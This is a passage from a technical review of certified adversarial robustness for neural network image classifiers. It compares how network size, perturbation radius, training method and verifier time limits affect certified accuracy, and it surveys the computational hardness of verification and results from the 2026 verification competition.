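The better size can depend on the perturbation radius. A small network sometimes certifies more images than a large one at a large radius but fewer at a small radius. However, the clearest published reversals disappear with a different training method, so they do not show that small networks are generally better against large perturbations.

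### Certified accuracy as a curve

Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at radius ε = 0 and can only fall as ε grows, because an image no longer counts as certified once ε exceeds its certified radius. It may fall at different rates for two networks, so which one has the higher certified accuracy can depend on ε.

Suppose a large network and a small one are tested on the same ten images. The large network misclassifies one image and is certified on the others at radii of 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, in units of 1/255. The small network misclassifies three and is certified on the others at 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

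| Radius (invented data) | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 2/255 | 90% | 70% |
| 4/255 | 50% | 60% |
| 6/255 | 10% | 40% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 30% |

The large network has higher certified accuracy up to 3/255, and the small one does from there to 10/255. Which network looked better would therefore depend on whether a study tested only at 2/255 or only at 8/255. The area under each curve equals the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The small network's average is higher, at 4.5 versus 3.6, although it misclassifies three times as many images.

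In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues argue against judging networks at a single radius ε, because two networks can have similar certified accuracy there even if one tolerates barely more than ε on most images and the other tolerates far more. They instead estimate each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which a complete verifier proves the network's answer correct. Their search tests several radii in parallel and stops any query that another result has already settled.

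For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. If two such networks are equally accurate without perturbation but have different values of σ, their curves cross exactly once, where

ln ε = (μ₁σ₂ − μ₂σ₁) / (σ₂ − σ₁).

For instance, a network with a median critical ε of 0.03 and σ = 0.5 certifies more inputs than one with a median of 0.025 and σ = 0.8 up to a radius of about 0.041. Beyond that, the network with the lower median certifies more, because its values are more spread out. Crossing curves are therefore unsurprising, though they may cross at a radius where both networks certify almost nothing.

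Bosman and colleagues list no main findings about network size. They find that an image's critical ε usually correlates strongly across networks, so some images are hard for nearly all of them. In some cases, though, a perturbation that changes one network's prediction is far too small to change another's.

### One network at several radii, or a new one for each?

Crossing curves do not prove that the best size depends on the radius, because the networks may have been trained for different radii. Suppose the large network in the invented example had been trained for perturbations of 3/255 and the small one for 8/255. Each would then do best near its own training radius. If the large network certified 35% of images at 8/255 after retraining for that radius, it would beat the small one at both radii.

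To choose a size for a given radius, one should therefore compare networks retrained for that radius. Testing one trained network at several radii instead shows how robust that network is if attackers make larger changes than its designers expected.

Gowal and colleagues trained each of their three network sizes on MNIST for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then tested all 12 networks at radii from 0 to 0.45. They plotted a curve for each network, and a curve for each size showing the best result from its four networks at every test radius. The best-of-four curves are the relevant ones for choosing a size, but a single network may not match its size's curve at every radius.

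*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides exact figures for the same three architectures. Its method, CROWN-IBP, uses linear bounds mainly early in training and usually shifts to interval bounds as the training radius grows. The table gives results for one network of each size, trained on MNIST for a radius of 0.4.

| Test radius | Small | Medium | Large | Large minus small |
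|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.04% | 97.63% | 98.18% | 1.14 points |
| 0.2 | 93.89% | 94.65% | 95.87% | 1.98 points |
| 0.3 | 90.56% | 91.46% | 92.98% | 2.42 points |
| 0.4 | 83.96% | 85.03% | 87.41% | 3.45 points |

The large network does better at every radius, and its lead in percentage points triples as the radius grows. However, its relative advantage shrinks, from 39% fewer failures than the small network at radius 0 to 22% fewer at 0.4. When both networks certify nearly every image, their scores can't differ by much, so the lead can widen simply because both fail more often at larger radii.

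Certified accuracy curves can also cross for networks of the same size. Zhang and colleagues trained the small architecture with plain IBP, using different weights for the ordinary loss. The version that kept a weight of one half certified more images at 0.3 than the version without any ordinary loss (86.01% against 85.58%), but fewer at 0.4 (75.84% against 76.60%). These differences could be noise, because when Gowal and colleagues trained the small network ten times for radius 0.4, the middle half of the results spanned 3.5 percentage points. For the same reason, a crossing between single runs of two sizes is weak evidence that the better size depends on the radius.

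### Where the smaller network won

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) report the clearest reversals in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Their training method encloses the possible outputs of each ReLU between straight lines, computes a bound on the worst-case loss, and minimises that bound. They retrained every network for each perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, the small, large and residual networks have 0.2, 2.5 and 4.2 million parameters, respectively. The residual network has extra connections that carry signals past some layers.

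| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 98.63% | 95.01% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 98.92% | 96.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 85.13% | 56.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 87.39% | 54.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 61.09% | 47.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 68.72% | 53.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 68.28% | 53.89% |
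| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 27.76% | 20.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 19.44% | 16.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 28.67% | 21.78% |

At the larger radius, the small network beats the large one by 2.6 points on MNIST and 4.2 on CIFAR-10. But the residual network, the biggest of the three, certifies the most CIFAR-10 images at both radii, though its lead over the small network shrinks from 6.6 points at the smaller radius to 1.0 at the larger. The large network's weaker result at 8/255 therefore seems to be due to that particular network or how it was trained, not to size itself.

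Wong and colleagues also built cascades, in which each new network trains only on the images that the previous ones could not certify. In three of the four settings, a cascade of small networks certified more images than a cascade of large ones. On MNIST at 0.3, for example, the small cascade certified 66.36% and the large one 58.38%. Residual cascades again did best on CIFAR-10. These figures count an image if any network in the cascade certifies it. That does not guarantee the cascade's final answer, because an attacker might still move the image to a point where an earlier network certifies the wrong class.

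The reversals disappear with CROWN-IBP. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, who retrained for each radius. It gives the best result from three weights on the ordinary loss.

| Radius | Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 43.68% | 46.32% | 44.81% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 47.43% | 50.43% | 53.97% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 27.75% | 28.02% | 29.19% |
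| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 29.24% | 31.06% | 33.06% |
| 16/255 | IBP | 21.29% | 21.35% | 21.88% |
| 16/255 | CROWN-IBP | 21.59% | 22.08% | 23.20% |

The small and medium architectures here closely resemble the ones that Wong and colleagues call small and large. At 8/255, the smaller of the two did 4.2 points better than the larger with Wong and colleagues' training method, but 1.8 points worse with CROWN-IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, it did 2.6 points better with their method and about one point worse with CROWN-IBP.

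Under CROWN-IBP, the large network's lead over the small one shrinks as the radius grows, from 6.5 points at 2/255 to 3.8 at 8/255 and 1.6 at 16/255. This is partly because a network that gives every image the same label still certifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images, so networks that certify about 22%, as these do at 16/255, have little room to differ. After subtracting that 10% from both scores, the large network certifies 17% more than the small one at 2/255, 20% more at 8/255 and 14% more at 16/255. The method also differs at 2/255, where the researchers kept the linear bounds throughout training and used them for verification.

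Zhang and colleagues report 42 comparisons between the small and large networks across all the radii, both methods and all three weight settings, though many reuse the same MNIST networks. The small network does better in two of them, both on CIFAR-10 with plain IBP, by 0.54 points at 2/255 and 0.20 points at 16/255. With plain IBP at 2/255, the medium network does best in all three weight settings, although they write that the large network performs best in all settings.

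Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver with a fallback, which can change the ranking. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they certified 43.57%, 45.22% and 50.02% of images for their small, medium and large networks. At 8/255, they certified 27.07%, 27.67% and 32.04%, so the large network's lead over the small one fell only from 6.5 points to 5.0.

But Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's group that the large network's result at 8/255 needed an additional loss on images attacked with PGD. Without that loss, the large network certified 27.09%, level with the small network and slightly below the medium one. It is unclear whether the smaller networks were also trained with the extra loss, so the five-point lead may come more from training than from size.

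The MNIST results at 0.4 are more reliable because they come from ten runs per size. With interval bounds, the median certified accuracy was 75.06% for the small network, 81.98% for the medium one and 83.67% for the large one. The interquartile ranges don't overlap, so size clearly helped even at this very large radius. Mao and colleagues' gains from width on CIFAR-10 also show no consistent trend between 2/255 and 8/255.

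### A larger network that seemed not to help

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, sought guarantees in several norms at once. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single affine function in each. Their training method, MMR-Universal, pushes the borders of these regions and the boundaries between classes away from each training image. It measures distance in both the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm, which sums the sizes of all the changes. They prove that protection in both norms gives useful protection in the norms between them, including ℓ2.

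They also trained Wong and colleagues' large architecture and reported no significant improvement over their small one. However, to save computation, they used a tighter mixed-integer verifier for ℓ∞ only on the small networks, so the comparison is not a fair test of size. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 36.2% for the small network and 30.4% for the large one. The large network's accuracy under attack was 42.9%, so its true robust accuracy could be well above the small network's.

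For ℓ1 and ℓ2, Croce and Hein used the same verifier for both network sizes. The large network certified more images in six of eight comparisons, and the small network certified more in the other two, both on a set of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the large network led by 4.7 points for ℓ2 but only 0.1 for ℓ1. Croce and Hein certified only the first 1,000 test images and tested one radius per norm on each dataset, so their results cannot show whether the effect of size changes with the radius.

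### Looser bounds

As the radius grows, more ReLU neurons become unstable, which means that the verifier can't tell whether they are on or off. A linear bound is exact for a stable neuron but not for an unstable one. If a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line overstates its output at zero by

−lu / (u − l).

If a neuron's input is centred on 0.6 and perturbations can move it by up to 0.5, the input stays positive and the neuron adds no error. If they can move it by up to 1, the input ranges from −0.4 to 1.6 and the error at zero is 0.32. A large network has more neurons whose input range can cross zero as perturbations grow, so its bounds may deteriorate faster.

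If loose bounds caused a reversal, the large network should do worse under certification but not under attack. This is the pattern in both of the small network's wins over the large one in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues:

| Radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 42.06% | 46.36% |
| 2/255 | Large | 41.52% | 49.46% |
| 16/255 | Small | 21.29% | 22.48% |
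| 16/255 | Large | 21.09% | 23.05% |

The large network may therefore be more robust in both cases. Running a tighter verifier on the same networks could show whether it is.

Loose bounds are a less convincing general explanation for reversals at large radii, because IBP training tightens the bounds more at larger radii. For Gowal and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network, the exact solver's advantage over interval bounds shrank from 5.9 points at a radius of 2/255 to 0.5 points at 8/255.

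The choice of verifier can also make certified accuracy fall much faster as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues verified a small IBP-trained architecture with both interval bounds and CROWN, a linear method that usually gives tighter bounds. On MNIST, interval bounds certified 94.17% at radius 0.1 and 89.32% at 0.3, while CROWN certified 92.95% and 34.74%. The training had tightened the interval bounds but not the linear ones. A comparison of network sizes across radii therefore needs a verifier that suits the training method, or a complete one.

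### Heavier regularization

For a two-layer network, Wong and colleagues show that their robust loss includes a penalty on the weights that is proportional to ε. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 quadruples this penalty for the same weights. They observe that many filters in their trained networks become exactly zero, so much of a large network's nominal capacity goes unused.

This fits the result at 8/255 better than looseness at test time does. Their large network classified only 19.44% of unperturbed images correctly, about eight points fewer than the small one. Certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so a tighter verifier could not have raised the large network's certified accuracy above 19.44%. The MNIST result at 0.3 is less clear, because the large network had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the small one.

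Zhang and colleagues found further signs of excessive regularization when they tracked the size of one layer's weights in a small MNIST network as the training radius rose from 0 to 0.3. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2. The share of images the method failed to certify also rose sharply. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the uncertified share did not jump. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the linear bounds force the network to keep its weights too small.

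The effects of loose bounds and regularization are hard to separate during training, because looser bounds lead to heavier regularization. Heavy regularization does not always favour small networks. Gowal and colleagues saw very sparse filters after IBP training and concluded that larger networks are often preferable because they have more spare capacity.

If regularization is the cause, the large network should do poorly on its training images as well as on new ones. Its results should also improve when researchers tune the weight of the robust loss separately for each network size.

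### Overfitting and timeouts

Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern on the training images, with the large network certifying more of them than the small one but fewer of the test images. Wong and colleagues suspected overfitting when they widened an MNIST network at radius 0.1. Certified accuracy rose from 93.49% at the starting width to 95.21% at eight times that width, then fell to 94.73% at sixteen times. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed between the last two widths, and a half-point drop in certified accuracy between single runs could have other causes.

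There is little evidence that overfitting explains reversals at large ℓ∞ radii. Zhang and colleagues observed overfitting on MNIST mainly when the training radius was small, and reduced it by training for a larger radius than they tested. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the critical values of training and test images, whether training was ordinary or adversarial. Their main MNIST analysis used only images that the networks classified correctly, so it could miss overfitting that causes misclassification. Overfitting is still a plausible explanation elsewhere, such as for the LipNeXt networks whose CIFAR-10 curves crossed when they were trained without synthetic data.

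Timeouts cannot have caused the reversals in Wong and colleagues' or Zhang and colleagues' results, because both groups computed bounds directly instead of running a search with a time limit. Timeouts matter more for complete verifiers. For one small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues counted 3 timeouts at radius 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3, so the effect was small but grew with the radius. On some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, Bosman and colleagues found complete verification too slow to produce dependable distributions.

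Longer time limits would show whether timeouts explain the large network's lower certified accuracy. If the gap closes as the limit rises, it was due to too little computation. Studies can also report timeouts separately from images with a known error, which shows how much certified accuracy could rise.

A single experiment could test all four explanations. It would retrain and tune networks of each size for each radius, repeat every run, and measure certified accuracy on both training and test images. It would also attack the same networks and verify them with several methods and time limits. None of the studies above reports all these measurements for the same networks.

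## How does the cost of verification grow with width and depth?

Each extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases a complete verifier has to check, so in the worst case verification time grows exponentially whether a network becomes wider or deeper. Real queries usually take far less time, but how much depends heavily on the number of inputs that can change, the network's layer types and its training. A network with 138 million parameters can therefore be easier to verify than one with 70,000.

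### Branch and bound

For a ReLU network, a typical branch-and-bound verifier works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation ball. If the bound is above zero, the input is robust.
2. Otherwise, search the ball for an error with an attack such as PGD. If the attack finds one, the query is settled.
3. If neither step succeeds, list the unstable neurons, which the bounds cannot show to be fixed on or off.
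4. Choose one unstable neuron and split the query into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
5. Bound the margin in each case. Drop every case whose bound is above zero and split the others again.

Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is affine there, so a linear program can find the exact minimum of the margin. This makes the verifier complete.

For example, let x lie in [−1, 1], and let two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The margin is 1.2 minus their sum. That sum equals |x|, which is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the network is robust. IBP gives each hidden unit the interval [0, 1], so its lower bound on the margin is 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, which is too low to certify robustness.

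Both neurons are unstable. If the first is on, x lies between 0 and 1, which turns the second off, and the margin is at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If the first is off, only the second can contribute, and the margin is again at least 0.2. Splitting on the first neuron therefore settles the query with two cases, although two neurons have four combinations of on and off.

At worst, the verifier can't drop any cases early, and u unstable neurons lead to 2^u final cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a billion for 30. A verifier bounding 10,000 cases a second would take less than two minutes for 20 neurons, about 30 hours for 30, and three and a half years for 40.

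*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much branching adds in practice. The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines. It adjusts the slopes of these lines (the α) to tighten the bound, and uses further variables (the β) to include each split's on-or-off condition in the bound. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple runs an attack and computes linear bounds with adjusted slopes, but never splits. On the main track's 3,373 queries, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The difference in proofs was much larger, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

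This comparison somewhat overstates the value of branching. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and the designers of several query sets had removed the images whose robustness simple linear bounds could prove.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2^3,072. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

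### The cost of one bounding pass

The total computation is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the computation needed to bound each one. For a fully connected network with L layers and w entries in the input and every layer, running the network once takes about Lw² multiplications, and IBP takes about twice as many.

CROWN-style linear bounds take more computation. To bound a neuron, the verifier writes the neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces each unstable ReLU with one of its enclosing lines. It then works backwards through the layers until the bound depends only on the network's input. In the two-neuron example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the proof needs no split.

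Running the backward pass for all w neurons in a layer means multiplying w × w matrices, which takes about w³ multiplications for each earlier layer. The verifier must repeat this pass for every layer, because the lines that bound a ReLU depend on the range of its input. Computing lower and upper bounds for a whole network of L layers takes about L(L − 1)w³ multiplications. With seven layers of 250 neurons, that is about 656 million multiplications, compared with 875,000 for IBP.

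The next table shows the effect of doubling either dimension. The last column assumes that the same share of neurons remains unstable.

| Change | Parameters | IBP pass | Linear-bound pass | Worst-case number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width | × 4 | × 4 | × 8 | squared |
| Double the depth | × 2 | × 2 | about × 4 | squared |

Doubling the width increases the computation per pass more than doubling the depth does, but it also adds more parameters. If the parameter count quadruples, a linear-bound pass takes 8 times as much computation when the extra parameters come from width and about 16 times as much when they come from depth. A GPU can also process all the neurons in a layer in parallel, but it has to process the layers one after another.

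The number of cases can outweigh all of this. Going from 20 unstable neurons to 40 raises the worst-case number from about a million to about a trillion. Greater depth may also increase the share of neurons that are unstable, because bounds are looser in later layers, though training can reduce that share.

There is therefore a tradeoff between loose bounds, which are quick to compute but need many splits, and tight bounds, which take longer but need few. Tight bounds are often worth the extra computation, because avoiding ten levels of splitting can reduce the number of cases by a factor of about a thousand. But they may help little if training has already made the interval bounds tight.

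### Narrow networks can be hard to verify

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Finding an error is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed error quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every network. Proving that no error exists is coNP-complete, so some robust inputs may have no short proof.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that finding an error is still NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four neurons.

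The proof builds a narrow network that simulates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes bits on a tape. The network stores the tape as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. The bits 1, 0 become 0.31 in base 4, which is 0.8125 in decimal. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates a gap between numbers that start with different bits, so a continuous function can distinguish them. For instance, ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3) equals 0 if the first digit is 1 and equals 1 if it is 3. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit then puts the next bit's digit first.

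The network needs to carry only four numbers from layer to layer:

- the part of the tape to the left of the machine's reading head,
- the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape,
- a scratch value for intermediate results,
- a flag that becomes positive, and stays positive, if the machine reads an invalid digit.

The flag is necessary because a verification query covers a continuous region, and almost none of its points encode a tape. Each block of layers carries out one step of the machine, so more steps need more layers but no extra width. Deciding whether some input leads to a given output then means deciding whether some tape makes the machine accept within a set number of steps, which is NP-complete.

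Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify because each layer is an increasing or decreasing function of a single number. Interval bound propagation (IBP) therefore finds the exact range by computing each layer's values at the two ends of its input interval. The case of two neurons per layer is still open.

Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with depth and not with width. They add that a worst-case analysis cannot explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. Their construction also differs from a network trained for robustness, because every move along the tape multiplies differences between inputs by 4, which amounts to a factor of about 10¹⁸ after 30 moves.

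### Shallow networks can be hard too

The conclusion about depth does not hold for networks with many inputs. The 2026 competition included SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns 3-SAT problems into networks with a single hidden layer. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that could quickly verify every network with one hidden layer could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

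A slightly simplified version of the encoding shows why. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The margin is a sum of two kinds of term:

- For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", add ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- For each variable x, add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

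No term is negative, so the margin reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The margin is positive at the centre of the region, where every input is one half. The network is therefore robust within an ℓ∞ radius of one half exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v hidden neurons, the same number as in Manino's benchmark. All its input weights are 1, −1 or 2, so the difficulty of verifying it does not come from extreme magnification.

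The two hardness results are consistent once we account for the number of inputs. Each hidden neuron in a one-layer network switches on or off along one hyperplane. With 2 inputs, the hyperplanes are lines, and 100 of them divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, which a verifier could check one by one. With at least 100 inputs, 100 neurons can produce all 2^100 combinations of on and off.

Depth can create many regions even with a single input. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each repeated application doubles the number of straight pieces. Twenty layers of two neurons therefore produce about a million pieces, while a single layer of 40 neurons produces at most 41.

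For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows at most polynomially with width but can grow exponentially with depth. The proof by Bournez and colleagues uses networks with only four inputs, which is why only depth matters there. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so a single wide layer can make verification intractable. Bournez and colleagues list as an open problem how the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, which they regard as the quantity that matters for complete verifiers in practice.

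Even a provably hard class of problems contains many easy cases. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 SAT ReLU queries, typically in less than a second, even though the formulas had up to 100 variables. Two other verifiers, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying assignment for all 50 satisfiable formulas but did not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable.

### What verifiers can settle in practice

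The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, including every query about malware classifiers. Vibecheck, which its developers built mostly with an AI coding tool in two months, came second with 3,108.

The table below sets α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks beside the size of the networks. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

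| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
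| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest and largest networks in the table have no unsettled queries. The vision transformers account for 77 of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN failed to settle in the whole track, although each has less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16.

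These rates depend on the queries and time limits that each benchmark's designers chose, as well as on how hard the networks are to verify. For ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers left out images whose robustness simple linear bounds could prove. Time limits range from 30 seconds per query for CORA to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

α,β-CROWN settled 84% of the CORA queries, but mostly by finding counterexamples, so the high rate does not mean that the networks are robust. It was also much faster at finding counterexamples than proofs. On TinyImageNet, a counterexample usually took just over a second, while a proof typically took 20 to 40 seconds.

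### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The cost of verification depends on the query as well as the network. For example, the VGG-16 benchmark includes changes to as little as a single pixel and changes to the whole image. The network's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, but each of its filters covers only 3 × 3 pixels. A single pixel can therefore affect at most nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 neurons. All other neurons in that layer keep fixed values, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

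α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on 15 of the 18 VGG-16 queries. It took more than 17 minutes on each of the other three, and only one other verifier settled any of them. The most likely explanation is that the queries allow different numbers of pixels to change, but Ladner and colleagues do not report those numbers. Under the ViT benchmark's 100-second limit, α,β-CROWN would have left those three queries unsettled.

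The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. The largest has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, but α,β-CROWN's time per proof rose only from about one second to about eight. Another verifier, also called CORA, took between 3 seconds and more than 9 minutes on the proofs it completed. How quickly verification time grows therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

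A query can be hard to verify even when the network has few inputs. The LSNC-ReLU network has 6 inputs and 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its queries. PyRAT and NNV found several counterexamples but completed no proofs. The queries concern whether a drone's controller remains stable over whole regions of possible states, rather than in a small ball around one input.

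Vision transformers are hard to verify because attention uses products and softmax functions, which are curved. A ReLU becomes linear once it is fixed as on or off, but splitting a curved function into cases only tightens its bounds and never makes it exactly linear. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark uses only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 queries.

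The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in the ViT benchmark, in about a second each, including those on which every other verifier failed. However, Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed nearly all the images with a known counterexample. A verifier that returned "robust" for every query would therefore be hard to catch. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

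The difficulty of a query also depends on the perturbation radius. A query is often easy when the radius is far below the largest one at which the network is robust, because a loose bound is enough to prove robustness. It is also often easy when the radius is far above that limit, because an attack quickly finds an error. The traffic-sign benchmark tests each image at five radii from 1 to 15 brightness levels. α,β-CROWN refuted most of these queries within a few seconds. The order of the published results suggests that eight of the nine unsettled queries had the smallest radius. The benchmark's networks also use an activation function that jumps between −1 and 1, where most other networks use a ReLU, and no verifier proved any of the queries about them.

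The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its designers took existing networks and rewrote them to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. The expression

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but each of its two neurons is on for some inputs and off for others. The rewritten network is exactly as robust over this range as the original, but a verifier may have far more cases to check. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in this benchmark, PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52.

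### Better verifiers change what counts as hard

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2^300 combinations of on and off. Verification times originally ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

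PyRAT improved sharply from 2025 to 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition it proved 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable SAT ReLU formulas and 40 of 194 queries about networks used in databases and video streaming. In 2026, it proved 39 of the formulas and 163 of the queries. Part of the gain probably came from hardware, because PyRAT's machine had a GPU in 2026 but not in 2025.

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The set of queries changed between the two years, so this increase does not measure progress precisely.

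Published counts can also conflict. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. At least 19 queries were therefore reported as both robust and not robust, so the two counts cannot both be right. The conflict may arise because NNV can use a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### How a time limit can make a large network look less robust

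Certified accuracy counts a timeout the same as a failure to be robust. Suppose a small network and a wide one are both truly robust on 70 of 100 images. For the small network, 50 of the proofs take 10 seconds, 15 take 90 seconds and 5 take 600 seconds. If every proof takes eight times as long for the wide network, the scores are as follows:

| Time limit per image (invented data) | Small network certified | Wide network certified |
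|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 seconds | 70% | 65% |
| 5,000 seconds | 70% | 70% |

The wide network appears less robust until the limit is long enough for its slowest proofs.

Real results have the same uncertainty. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained standard and wide versions of CNN7 with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below is certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out, which is the highest possible true robust accuracy.

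| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
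| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, so either could be more robust. If the same share of timed-out images is robust for both, the wide network is more robust only if that share is above about 74%. The wide network is also more accurate without an attack, so part of its lower certified accuracy may reflect a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

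At 8/255, timeouts are rare for both networks and occur at almost the same rate, so they probably do not explain the standard network's smaller lead. The standard network has far fewer timeouts at this radius than at 2/255, probably because training for a larger radius tightens the bounds.

The results also show that greater width can make verification harder in practice, contrary to a literal reading of the theory of narrow networks. They don't show how depth affects verification. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark includes networks with four and six convolutional layers, but α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries, so the results could reveal almost no difference between the two depths.

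Raising the time limit would narrow the uncertainty but take much more computing time. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and these used about 35 days of computing time. A limit ten times as long could take more than 300 further days on the same hardware, and some queries might still be unsettled.

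## Can a network be shrunk or retrained to make it easier to verify?

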